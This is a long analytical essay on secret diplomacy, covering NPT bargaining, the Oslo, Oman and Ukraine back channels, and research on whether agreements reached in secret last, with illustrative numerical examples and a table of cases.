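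A country might also take the payment and cheat. If cheating goes undetected with probability q, and the country receives exactly the minimum payment, the penalty for being caught must be at least q(z − c)/(1 − q) + d. In the example, this minimum penalty is 8 if inspectors miss half of all cheating and 20 if they miss three-quarters, so better inspection reduces the penalty that must be threatened.

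A treaty offers every member the same terms, so each must be paid as much as the most reluctant one demands. Separate deals avoid this, but each one takes effort to negotiate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten countries would accept payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and that every negotiation costs 3.

| Countries to bring in | Cost of one treaty | Cost of separate deals |
|---|---|---|
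| The five cheapest | 5 × 5 + 3 = 28 | 15 + 5 × 3 = 30 |
| All ten | 10 × 10 + 3 = 103 | 55 + 10 × 3 = 85 |

A single treaty is cheaper for countries that are easy to persuade, and separate deals save money on those that are harder to persuade. Verdier therefore expects the nuclear powers to write a modest treaty and offer private inducements to countries that need more. They will exclude and punish a country whose price is still too high. For example, if keeping a country non-nuclear is worth 12 to them, they will not pay 13.

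He finds countries in all three groups. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly and gained access to American reactor fuel. Sweden had the means to build a bomb, and its prime minister said in 1963 that his decision depended on whether West Germany got one, so the treaty itself gave him the assurance he needed. Members of NATO and the Soviet bloc also had a superpower's protection. When Washington pressured South Korea in the 1970s, it also promised to keep American troops there. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty.

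Verdier used ratification dates to test the theory, estimating how different factors changed the rate at which the remaining countries joined. His largest sample had 157 countries, of which 151 ratified. A lasting rivalry with a neighbour lowered the rate by 41 per cent, and a superpower's guarantee raised it by 71 per cent. American aid made little difference. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, joined more slowly.

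The result for guarantees became statistically significant only when Verdier separated out members of the Rio Pact, the American-led alliance in Latin America, who joined 57 per cent more slowly than other countries. He has no ready explanation for their slowness. Latin American governments may have felt less need for another treaty because they had signed their own against nuclear weapons in 1967. NATO's guarantee was also almost twenty years old by 1968, so it was hardly a reward for signing, although losing it would have been a strong threat.

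Verdier also found that countries joined the treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He blames a split among the countries that sold nuclear fuel and equipment, which made it harder to punish countries that stayed out. Countries joined faster in the 1990s, when the suppliers were cooperating again, but the Cold War had also just ended, and his test cannot separate the effects of the two. Ratification also does not prove compliance, since Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all broke their obligations while they were members.

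The two theories fit together fairly well. Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers act as one, and Coe and Vaynman explain why they might. But Verdier also assumes that the nuclear powers know what it would take to get each country to join. In 1967 they did not, and they found out through the arguments in Geneva and within NATO.

### The promises still owed

Verdier's model leaves out the disarmament pledge. He says in a footnote that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept it and that this has caused trouble at every review conference, which members hold every five years. Non-nuclear states were at a disadvantage because they renounced the bomb on joining, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate, with no deadline.

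"Never delivered" slightly overstates the failure, since the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended, and the nuclear powers are now modernising or expanding their forces.

The treaty's limited duration gave other members a second chance to bargain. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new disarmament commitments and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. After that, they could no longer use the threat of expiry. The 2015 review conference failed over the Middle East promise that had helped secure the extension, when the United States blocked a plan for a conference on the zone.

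The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document. It was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts and decided not to put the last one to the members. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused that wording and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

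On that account, disarmament was not the immediate cause, nor was it in 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. But Inter Press Service (2026) reported that the final draft of 2026 had already weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' obligations, and many delegations besides Iran's criticised it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks as well as the war in Iran. Removing the Iranian passage might have produced a document, but it would have offered little to members who wanted the pledge kept.

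Members have not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty over its failed conferences. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Frustrated governments instead wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. This suggests that the broken promise has damaged the Non-Proliferation Treaty's authority more than its membership.

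The other half of Coe and Vaynman's theory may now be in more doubt. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published by the Quincy Institute in January 2026, describes how Russia and China once helped to impose sanctions on North Korea and negotiate limits with Iran, but now obstruct such efforts. It also notes that the United States abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A non-nuclear state can tolerate slow disarmament if it trusts the great powers to stop its neighbour from building a bomb, but that trust is harder to keep when those powers protect different neighbours.

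## What happens when an excluded party can block the result?

The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed their text to other governments while there was still time to change it. Negotiators in three later channels were less careful, although each agreement needed the cooperation of people they had left out. In 1993 Israel and the PLO reached the Oslo agreement without telling the Palestinian delegation in Washington. American and Iranian officials met in Oman in 2012 and 2013 before telling the other powers in the nuclear talks. In late 2025 American and Russian envoys worked on a plan for Ukraine to give up land its army still held.

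### What the Palestinian delegation wanted

The Palestinians in Washington and the PLO's negotiators near Oslo wanted different kinds of agreement. According to Wanis-St. John, most Palestinian leaders in the West Bank and Gaza had long resisted step-by-step deals and wanted a complete Israeli withdrawal. The PLO's leaders, who lived in exile in Tunis, gradually accepted smaller steps. They may have hoped to replace Egypt and Jordan as the parties Israel and the United States preferred to deal with.

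The Declaration of Principles followed the PLO's approach. It provided for limited self-government during a five-year interim period and postponed the questions of refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. Hanan Ashrawi, the delegation's spokeswoman, saw the text in late August 1993. She complained that the people who wrote it had clearly never lived under occupation, because they had postponed Jerusalem and the settlements without any guarantee that Israel would stop building.

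The delegation could not block the agreement, because it took its instructions from the PLO. But its complaint was well founded. Between 1993 and 2000 the number of settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, grew from roughly 110,000 to 190,000. Still, the delegates might not have got a better deal themselves. At the Washington talks, they had pressed Israel for almost two years to halt settlement building, and Israel had refused.

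### Secret talks after Oslo

The people with real power to block Oslo included Hamas, Israeli settlers and Likud, the main Israeli opposition party. None of them belonged to either Palestinian team. The Israeli parliament approved the Declaration by only 61 votes to 50, and opponents had something new to attack at every later stage.

The first stage was an Israeli withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. After two summits failed in late 1993, Ahmed Qurei' and the Israeli official Uri Savir, who had led the Oslo talks, resumed them secretly in Norway, France, Egypt and Switzerland. On 25 February 1994 a settler killed 29 Palestinian worshippers in Hebron, and the PLO suspended all negotiations. Israel sent two delegations to Tunis to bring Yasir Arafat back to the talks. Israel and the PLO signed the Gaza–Jericho agreement on 4 May, and the Israeli army completed this partial withdrawal three weeks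 later.

The Interim Agreement of September 1995, which covered much more of the West Bank, was about 400 pages long. Savir told Wanis-St. John that secrecy had led to "a detachment from public opinion". Understandings from the secret talks did not always reach the larger official teams, and some negotiators worried about how anyone would carry them out. One annex set up programmes to bring ordinary Israelis and Palestinians together, partly to build the public support that the process lacked. Israel's parliament approved the agreement by 61 votes to 59. On 4 November, five weeks after the signing, an Israeli opponent of the process killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin at a peace rally in Tel Aviv.

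Wanis-St. John concludes that the repeated use of back channels between 1994 and 1996 reinforced the uncertainties they were supposed to manage, above all about what spoilers would do, because each surprise put spoilers on guard against the next. Leaders also faced what he calls an implementation dilemma, in which they lost the trust of the groups they had excluded if they carried out an agreement and the trust of the other side if they didn't.

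Benjamin Netanyahu, the Likud leader who became prime minister in 1996, opposed the process but also used a secret channel. His envoy Isaac Molho and Qurei' prepared the Wye River agreement of 1998, but Netanyahu's government failed to carry out most of it. Wanis-St. John observes that a back channel makes an agreement easier to renegotiate but no easier to implement.

### Was secrecy what ruined Oslo?

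Wanis-St. John claims only that back channels partly explain the return to violence, and there are strong rival explanations. Rabin's murder removed the leader best able to reassure Israelis about security. In February and March 1996, Hamas and Islamic Jihad killed about 60 people in bombings. Netanyahu won the election in May by less than one percentage point, so the bombings alone could have decided the result. Settlement building continued under both Labour and Likud governments, which convinced many Palestinians that they were losing land during the interim period.

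The most committed opponents also objected to the agreements' terms. Hamas rejected Israel's existence, and many settlers would have fought any withdrawal from the West Bank, however openly Rabin had negotiated it. Secrecy is more likely to have mattered for people between these two camps, who might have supported a compromise if their leaders had argued for it earlier.

King Hussein and Israeli leaders also prepared the Israel-Jordan peace treaty partly in secret, but the Israeli parliament approved it in October 1994 by 105 votes to 3, and it is still in force. The treaty required Israel to give up little land, and most of its terms could take effect quickly. Secrecy seems to have done more harm at Oslo because that agreement demanded more from the people left out and gave them years to resist. This fits Wanis-St. John's advice to use secrecy early, reduce it as the process goes on, and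 carry out agreements quickly.

### The Oman channel

The public talks on Iran's nuclear programme were between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran said it was enriching uranium for reactors, but the same process can produce material for a bomb, and the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop. In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, secretly met Iranian officials in Muscat, the capital of Oman, whose ruler had offered to help.

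William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013. He told the Iranians that Washington would explore letting them enrich some uranium under strict limits and inspection. This was the essential concession for Iran, and the other five powers did not know the United States had made it. The talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end Iran's isolation, won the presidential election in June.

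President Obama told Netanyahu about the channel on 30 September 2013, three days after phoning Rouhani. Israeli press reports said that Israel's intelligence services had already noticed the contacts. American officials told the other five powers that autumn, though accounts differ on exactly when. Saudi Arabia and most of its Gulf neighbours were angry that they had learned so late, and that Oman, a fellow member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, had helped to hide the talks. Nawaf Obaid, an adviser to the Saudi royal family, said "We were lied to", and insisted that the problem was how Washington had made the deal, not the deal itself. He may have been tactful, because Saudi leaders had many objections to an agreement that would make Iran richer.

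### France's objections at Geneva

When foreign ministers gathered in Geneva on 8 November, they had a draft that American and Iranian officials had largely prepared. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, said on the radio the next morning that France would not be part of a "fool's game". He objected mainly that the draft did too little to stop work on a reactor at Arak, which could produce plutonium for weapons, and that it was too weak on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade than ordinary reactor fuel.

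The meeting broke up without an agreement on 10 November, but the ministers returned and signed an interim deal two weeks later. Iran promised not to install the remaining major components at Arak or bring fuel and heavy water to the site. It also agreed to stop enriching above 5 per cent, and to dilute its 20 per cent uranium or convert it into a form that is harder to enrich further. In return it got about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

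France's objection delayed the deal by two weeks, and how much it changed the text is disputed. The Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote that someone had "gutted over half" of the American draft, while American officials regarded the revisions as modest. But the freeze at Arak was a real gain, because a reactor becomes very dangerous to bomb once it contains fuel. France could insist on the freeze because Washington needed all six powers to support the deal and keep up the remaining sanctions.

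The six powers and Iran then negotiated openly until July 2015, when they agreed on stricter limits. Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years and would remove the core of the Arak reactor. Washington also offered military support to governments still outside the talks. In May 2015 it promised Gulf leaders faster arms deliveries, and in 2016 it signed a ten-year, $38 billion military aid agreement with Israel.

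### Why did the United States withdraw in 2018?

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran on 8 May 2018. Israel had lobbied against the agreement from the start. Netanyahu addressed the US Congress in March 2015 to oppose it, and a week before the withdrawal he presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian archive. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates welcomed Trump's decision. The withdrawal could therefore look like revenge by the governments that Obama had not told about the secret talks.

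American politics better explains the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Obama had not submitted it as a treaty because he had no prospect of getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. That September, every Republican senator supported a measure to reject the deal, but it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance. Their complaints were mostly about the terms, such as limits that expired and the absence of any curb on missiles. They had also had two months to study the text, so the terms were no surprise to their party in 2018.

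The behaviour of the other partners supports this explanation. France, Britain, Germany, Russia and China had all been excluded from the Oman channel, and all five stayed in the agreement after the United States left. If the secrecy had done lasting damage, it should have weakened their commitment to the agreement. Telling Netanyahu about the talks in 2012 probably would not have won him over, since he opposed any Iranian enrichment, and he might well have exposed them.

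Exclusion may still have made the opposition louder, because critics could point to the hidden meetings as proof that Obama was too eager. A ratified treaty would have been harder to abandon, but a later president could still have withdrawn from it, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved 88 to 2.

### Who wrote the 28-point plan?

Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, wanted to repeat the method they had used in Gaza of drafting a plan first and then getting both sides to accept it. According to Axios' *How Trump's 28-point plan for Ukraine shocked the world* (2025), their first draft came out of meetings in Miami with Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Putin who also runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund. Dmitriev said he was there from 24 to 26 October 2025. His visit was public, but the drafting stayed secret until Axios'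 *Scoop* (2025) revealed it on 19 November.

The talks excluded Ukraine, its allies and "even some key US officials", according to Nardelli and Parker (2025). American officials said Rustem Umerov, Ukraine's national security chief, had helped with the plan, but Umerov called his role technical and denied approving any of it. A White House official told Politico, "We don't really care about the Europeans" (quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). In what appeared to be a leaked recording, Dmitriev told a Kremlin aide that he would informally pass on a paper written from Russia's position and expected the Americans to stay close to it.

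Trump gave Ukraine until Thanksgiving, 27 November, to accept the plan. Britain, France and Germany responded with a counter-proposal that kept its structure and rewrote the parts they disliked most.

| Subject | 28-point plan | European counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Donetsk region | Ukraine leaves the part it holds, which becomes a demilitarised zone recognised in practice as Russian | Talks on territory begin only after a ceasefire, starting from the front line |
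| Ukraine's forces | At most 600,000 | At most 800,000 in peacetime |
| NATO membership | Ruled out permanently | Possible if all members agree |
| Frozen Russian assets | Part goes to American-led reconstruction, with half the profits to the United States | Stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage |

American, Ukrainian and European officials met in Geneva on 23 November and cut the plan to 19 points, leaving NATO and European Union matters for separate discussion. Trump's deadline passed. In early December Witkoff and Kushner took a revised plan to Putin, who rejected parts of it, as Vanguard's *Ukraine, US to meet for 3rd day* (2025) reported. By Christmas there was a 20-point text and a separate document on American security guarantees, which the US Congress would probably have to review, according to Fox News' *Zelenskyy encouraged by 'very good' Christmas talks with US*.

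In January 2026 Umerov announced that 90 per cent of the plan was agreed. Infobae's *Ucrania asegura que ya se ha cerrado el 90 por ciento* (2026) shows that he meant talks among Ukraine, the United States and European governments. Russia had accepted much less. American, Russian and Ukrainian officials held three rounds of talks in January and February, which led to an exchange of 157 prisoners from each side but no ceasefire.

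### Where the plan stands at the end of 2026

The three-sided talks then stopped for almost nine months, partly because of the war in Iran. In September the American envoys took new proposals to Kyiv, where President Zelensky still named territory as a main obstacle, as Dnews' *Ουκρανία* reported. When the three delegations met again in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk. Zoria (2026) wrote in *Day one in Abu Dhabi* that the Russian delegation had come to discuss Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire.

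American officials backed a workaround in which Ukraine would redraw the administrative boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk, so that Russia could claim to have conquered both regions while Ukraine kept the cities it still held. Ukraine refused, according to Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc*. Kushner had said European participation would be essential to progress, but European officials had to leave the room before the Russians entered because Moscow objected to them.

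Washington has also tried inducements and pressure. Putin turned down joint energy and aviation ventures, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump shelves plans for business deals with Russia* (2026), and the envoys reportedly went back to trading land for peace. An American official called that report untrue, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ziemia za pokój” zamiast wspólnych biznesów* (2026). The administration reportedly wants a deal before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump denies having set a deadline. Ukrainian officials fear that restrictions on a satellite communications system and late deliveries of Patriot interceptors are meant to weaken Ukraine's negotiating position, according to RMF24's *Pokój przed styczniem. Administracja Trumpa poinformowała Europę i Ukrainę*. Zelensky plans to appeal to the new Congress if Trump cannot persuade Putin to stop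 the war by the end of the year, according to an interview described in Glavred's *Трамп спешит с миром до января, Путин требует Донбасс*.

There was still no agreement in early December. The United States was drafting new proposals with European and Ukrainian officials and planned to show them to Russia afterwards, the reverse of the order in 2025. Kushner told reporters it was very important to Trump "that we're unified with Europe and Ukraine" (*Kushner Says US, Europe Working on Joint Proposals on Ukraine Conflict*, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, 2026). He had just briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in private, where senators of both parties reportedly answered "It is!" when he said that Putin saw NATO as aimed at him (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026). It was undecided whether the Europeans would get a seat in the talks with Russia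 (Aktuálně.cz, *Trumpův muž popsal detaily jednání s Putinem. Třem klíčovým věcem se vyhnul*, 2026).

### What blocking power did

France and Ukraine each stopped a draft that others had written, but France got a deal within two weeks and Ukraine has none after a year. To see why, suppose we rate possible nuclear deals from 0 to 10 by how strictly they limit Iran. In this invented example, Iran accepts anything up to 6, the United States wants at least 4, and France wants at least 5. A secret American–Iranian draft at 4.5 fails when France sees it, but all three would accept a deal between 5 and 6.

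As an illustration, settlements in Ukraine can be rated from 0 to 10 by how much they favour Russia. Russia wants at least 7, the United States accepts anything up to 9, and Ukraine accepts nothing above 4. The Americans and Russians can agree on any number from 7 to 9, but Ukraine will refuse all of them. Russia will then reject any revision that satisfies Ukraine, which is roughly what happened in December 2025. Leaving Ukraine out let the envoys write a plan quickly but did not narrow the gap between Moscow and Kyiv.

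Ukraine could block the deal because its army held the land that Russia wanted. It used that power before anyone had signed, and with European help it got most of the early terms rewritten. But its refusal has not brought peace closer, and Ukraine depends on American weapons and intelligence that Washington could withhold. If Putin had accepted the plan in December 2025, Trump might have pressed Ukraine much harder to sign.

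Oslo's opponents could not stop the signing, so they attacked the agreement while Israel and the PLO were carrying it out, Hamas through violence and Likud through elections. The staged withdrawals gave both groups time to do this. Israel and the Gulf states had no vote on the Iran agreement and could only encourage American politicians who already wanted to end it. Trump would probably have withdrawn without their encouragement.

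Washington could get Kyiv to concede more by offering stronger security guarantees or applying heavier pressure. But a Ukrainian government that signed under pressure would still have to order its troops out of fortified cities, and the army and parliament could resist that order, much as opponents of the Oslo accords resisted the Israeli withdrawals.

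## Do agreements reached in secret last less long?

The Oslo Accords and the bargain over the Turkish missiles both came out of secret talks, but only the missile bargain held. The closest statistical studies don't show that secrecy itself shortens an agreement's life. They mostly measure something else, such as whether enemies signed an agreement or how often rebels attacked. There is somewhat better evidence that agreements suffer when they leave out people whose help they need.

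### Why a simple comparison misleads

Adversaries tend to use secret channels for their hardest disputes, and this alone can make secrecy look harmful. In an invented example, governments settle 100 hard disputes and 100 easy ones. Agreements last in 30 per cent of the hard disputes and 80 per cent of the easy ones, whether or not the talks are secret. If negotiators use secret talks for 80 of the hard disputes and 20 of the easy ones, 40 of the 100 secret agreements last (24 hard and 16 easy), compared with 70 of the 100 open ones (6 hard and 64 easy). A researcher who compared only these totals would wrongly attribute the 30-point gap to secrecy.

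Statistical controls can narrow this gap if researchers can measure how hard each dispute was. But leaders often choose a secret channel for reasons that no dataset records, such as a private warning that a coalition partner would resign.

Some failed secret talks are missing from the record, which distorts the picture in the other direction. Kaya Uyar (2025), in *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations*, counted 95 secret contacts between the Colombian government and the National Liberation Army, a rebel group, from 1982 until the president disclosed the talks in 2014. None had produced a settlement. Researchers can find such contacts only through memoirs, leaks, interviews and declassified papers, and people write fewer memoirs about meetings that led nowhere. Secret talks therefore probably produce agreements less often than the known cases suggest. The known cases are a better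 guide to how long the agreements lasted, unless the agreements were secret too.

It is also hard to decide which agreements to count as secret. Colombia's government met another rebel group, the FARC, secretly in Cuba for six months in 2012, then announced the talks and negotiated for four more years. Although the talks had begun in secret, the public got to vote on the resulting agreement. Voters narrowly rejected it in October 2016, even after four years of acknowledged talks, and the two sides had to revise it.

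Rwanda had the opposite combination. The peace talks at Arusha, in Tanzania, were publicly known and run by official mediators, but the rebels got an extremist Hutu party, the CDR, removed from the government's delegation and banned from the future power-sharing government. The parties signed the final accords in August 1993, and the CDR and its associates took a leading part in the genocide the following April. Wanis-St. John (2008), in *Peace Processes, Secret Negotiations and Civil Society*, uses the case to show that exclusion can make an agreement easier to sign but harder to carry out. He does not claim that including the CDR would have prevented the killing, and it is difficult to see how it could have, since the party's allies were already arming militias and the major powers ignored a warning from the UN commander in Rwanda.

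### Secret talks in civil wars

Most of the statistical work concerns governments and rebels. Doyle and Hegele (2021), in *Talks before the talks*, assembled data on nearly all armed conflicts within states between 2005 and 2015. They found little evidence that contacts before formal negotiations made the two sides more likely to sign a peace agreement. Agreements were more common when there was mediation, and when the conflict was over who should govern the country rather than over territory.

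This result contradicts many case studies, in which early contacts seem to have been essential. Case studies usually start from talks that succeeded, so the disagreement may again come from the absence of failed talks. But Kaya Uyar points out that the dataset leaves out secret talks once official ones have begun, so it misses back channels that run alongside deadlocked official talks, as Oslo's did. She also distrusts its main source, a yearbook of peace processes whose own sources, as Doyle and Hegele acknowledge, are unclear. In any case, Doyle and Hegele measured whether the parties signed, not whether the peace lasted.

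Kaya Uyar's study examines whether the rank of the government's envoy matters in talks with rebels. It covers 56 randomly chosen armed groups that fought democratic governments between 1970 and 2015, with one observation for each group and government in each year, 1,226 in all. If the talks leak, a government can hardly disown a minister, though it can disown a junior official. She argues that rebels therefore take a minister's presence as a sign that the government is serious.

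Her argument helps reconcile Yarhi-Milo's theory of secret assurances with Pruitt's point about political cover, because governments choose how much deniability to keep when they decide whom to send.

In years when a secret contact included a president, prime minister, minister or military officer, the rebels carried out 17.6 per cent fewer terrorist attacks. With further controls, such as mediation and foreign support, the figure was 22.5 per cent. For a group that would otherwise have carried out 40 attacks, these percentages mean 31 to 33.

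These figures probably overstate what the envoys achieved. Governments may send ministers when they already expect the rebels to calm down. Kaya Uyar controls for the previous year's attacks, but this cannot capture what officials expected. Her comparison group also seems to combine years when only junior envoys met the rebels with years when nobody did, which makes it hard to conclude that junior envoys are useless. She also used a Poisson model, which is standard for counts but can make results look too certain when events come in bursts, as terrorist attacks often do.

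The study's results on ceasefires are more informative about durability. There were about 6 per cent fewer attacks in a year with a ceasefire and about 8 per cent more the year after, other things being equal. Kaya Uyar suggests that some groups use the pause to regroup. If so, a secret contact that produces a quiet year has not necessarily brought a settlement closer. Groups with foreign support carried out about twice as many attacks as they otherwise would have. The data do not show whether their sponsors were excluded from the talks, but a sponsor that dislikes a deal has the means to keep the war going.

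### Who signs and who takes part

Desirée Nilsson's *Anchoring the Peace* (2012) examined whether peace agreements from civil wars after the Cold War lasted longer when they included civil society groups, such as churches, women's organisations and human rights groups. Agreements that included these groups had a 64 per cent lower risk of failure. If 10 per cent of the other agreements failed each year, for example, 3.6 per cent of the inclusive ones would fail. After five years, about 83 per cent of the inclusive agreements would still stand, against 59 per cent of the others.

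This difference is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of secrecy, because an agreement could begin in secret talks and still give churches a role in the final text. The groups' involvement may also not explain the whole difference, since a government and rebels who are willing to share the process with outsiders may already be more committed to peace. Nilsson's earlier article *Partial Peace* (2008) offers weaker support for including every party. It found that rebel groups outside an agreement often went on fighting, but that this did not make the groups that had signed more likely to break it.

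Wanis-St. John and Darren Kew surveyed more than twenty peace processes and also found that peace lasted better where civil society took part. They add that civil society groups cannot always get a seat at the table and do not always need one, since groups outside the talks can influence negotiators who are willing to listen. In the journal issue that published their survey, two people who had worked on peacebuilding in Burundi warned that some ethnic groups there claiming to represent civil society had only sectarian aims.

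Secret channels make broad participation harder in ways that the negotiators may not notice. In *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, Corredor and Anderson (2024) argue that people who negotiate in secret, under uncertainty and with little trust, form a closed masculine circle that regularly shuts out women and their interests, and that this makes peace less sustainable. They review existing research but do not test whether agreements last longer when back channels include women.

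All this evidence comes from civil wars, so it applies only loosely to arms control. Rebels and soldiers have to live in the same country after a war, and a few hundred armed dissenters can restart the fighting. A missile treaty usually fails when a government withdraws from it or cheats. Arms control depends little on churches and trade unions, but it often requires the cooperation of legislatures, armies and allied governments, and it seems reasonable to expect trouble when negotiators ignore them. The size of the effect could be quite different, so the 64 per cent figure should not be applied to arms control.

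### Secret alliances and the outbreak of war

Research on secret alliances is about states, so it is closer to arms control, but most of its evidence comes from an older period. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, reports that more than 80 per cent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely covert. Covert military pacts were rare at other times.

Kuo explains this by how allies compare themselves with one another. If a government has a secret pact with one country and then signs a public pact with another, the secret partner may conclude that it now ranks second. It also cannot easily tell which commitment its ally would honour in a crisis, so it presses its ally to keep later pacts secret too. In statistical tests, Kuo found that states with secret pacts were more likely to choose secrecy again, and the result held under several checks on the method.

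Governments that simply preferred secrecy would show some of the same pattern, even if no partner pressed them. Bils and Smith explain the later disappearance of secret alliances differently. They argue that after 1945 the division into two blocs left less doubt about who was on whose side, and that nuclear weapons made advertising an ally more valuable. This may explain why secret alliances did not return, but on Kuo's dates they had already become rare about thirty years earlier.

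Kuo measured how secrecy in one commitment leads to secrecy in later ones, not how long the commitments lasted. His result still matters to a government considering its first secret commitment, because making a later one public may offend its partner in the first.

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) linked secret alliances to the outbreak of war. They attribute the link to mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well from fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 8 by fighting. If both think each has an even chance of winning, A will accept any share above 50 − 8 = 42, and B will concede up to 50 + 8 = 58, so they can settle. Now suppose A has a secret ally who raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent. A wants at least 62, but B, which does not know about the ally, still offers no more than 58.

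If A could prove it had the ally, B would concede up to 78 and they could settle again. But A may not want to reveal its plans, and B may think A is bluffing. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub concluded that secret alliances could plausibly trigger conflict and are important for understanding security relations. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that expects a war has good reason to seek a secret ally.

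The finding applies to arms control mainly when a side deal hides a source of strength, such as a promise of weapons or troops. Arms control negotiators more often hide a concession. An opponent that does not know about the concession may overestimate the other side's strength and so have a reason to avoid war.

### Pruitt's broad coalition

Pruitt agrees that heavy reliance on back channels can produce flimsy agreements, but he blames negotiators' use of them to reach a quick deal among a few people, not the channels themselves. Those left out have no investment in the agreement, which does not reflect their views. The negotiators may also avoid a basic issue that must be settled for the agreement to survive. Pruitt's example is the Israeli settlements, which he thinks Oslo's negotiators would have been more likely to confront if Palestinians from the West Bank had been in the talks.

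His remedy is to reach the final agreement in a front channel with a broad "central coalition", the set of groups that take part in the negotiation. A narrow coalition contains only the doves on each side. A broad one also has moderates and many hawks, but it need not include everyone. In Northern Ireland a breakaway group, the Real IRA, fought on, but it was small enough for the IRA to drive its leaders into exile. The hard-line Democratic Unionist Party refused to join the final talks and later blocked part of the agreement, but eventually worked within it.

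Back channels helped to build that coalition. For nine years, intermediaries reassured the British government, Irish nationalists and, towards the end, unionist groups that the others would make concessions. Open negotiations then produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, and the parties campaigned for it in a referendum. The Oslo negotiations lasted ten months and were entirely secret. Pruitt also mentions the 1979 talks that created Zimbabwe. Most of the groups that could overturn that agreement took part in the talks.

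The comparison is plausible but weak, because Northern Ireland and Oslo differed in many other ways, including how much land was in dispute and how tired the armed groups were of fighting. Time may have mattered more than breadth, since nine years gave the fighters longer to lose hope of winning.

Pruitt admits that broader talks near Oslo would have been harder and might have failed, so durability alone is a poor test. Suppose narrow talks have a 60 per cent chance of producing an agreement and 30 per cent of those agreements last, while broad talks have a 30 per cent chance and 70 per cent of their agreements last. Signed agreements from broad talks are then more than twice as likely to last, but the overall chance of a lasting agreement is similar, at 18 per cent for narrow talks and 21 per cent for broad ones.

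He makes one exception that matters for arms control. He writes that spoilers are not a problem if an agreement is "self-implementing", meaning it takes effect without further help from people outside the talks.

### The cases side by side

| Secret dealing | Excluded party | Blocking power | When it found out | What it received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | US Congress | Strong, through legislation | May 1947 | Nothing before it acted | Congress cut off atomic sharing in 1946 |
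| Yalta terms on China, 1945 | China | Weak | Officially after four months | Soviet promises of support and withdrawal | China signed, and Moscow returned the railways and Port Arthur by 1955 |
| Surrender contacts in Switzerland, 1945 | Soviet Union | Weak | Within days | An observer at Caserta | The surrender held, after a bitter quarrel |
| Jupiter missiles, 1962 | Turkey | Could delay removal | 1963, by its prime minister's account | Aid, aircraft and submarine cover | Missiles gone in six months |
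| Soviet missiles, 1962 | Cuba | Could refuse inspectors | When Khrushchev announced it | A conditional promise of no invasion | Missiles gone, with no formal guarantee |
| SALT I, 1971–72 | American officials | Strong at the Pentagon, weak elsewhere | The day before the 1971 announcement | New weapons programmes for the Pentagon | ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, the missile freeze five |
| Opening to China, 1971 | Japan | None | Minutes before the broadcast | Nothing | Held, and Japan recognised Beijing first |
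| Agreement on nuclear war, 1973 | Most NATO allies | Weak | Late in the talks or afterwards | Assurances about NATO | Still formally in force, little used |
| Core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–68 | States without nuclear weapons | Strong for West Germany, weak for India | Bonn by early 1967 | Changes to much of the text | In force, without India |
| Oslo, 1993 | Palestinian delegation, Hamas, settlers, Likud | Strong, except for the delegation | August 1993 | Nothing | Partly carried out, then collapsed |
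| Oman channel, 2012–13 | France and four other powers | Strong | Autumn 2013 | Stricter limits on Iran | Agreement in 2015, American withdrawal in 2018 |
| 28-point plan, 2025 | Ukraine | Strong | By the leak in November 2025 | A rewritten text | No agreement after a year |

The date of disclosure does not distinguish the agreements that lasted from those that did not. The bargain over Turkey's missiles held, although Turkey apparently learned of it after agreeing to give them up, while the Oslo agreement failed even though its opponents knew about it before the public signing.

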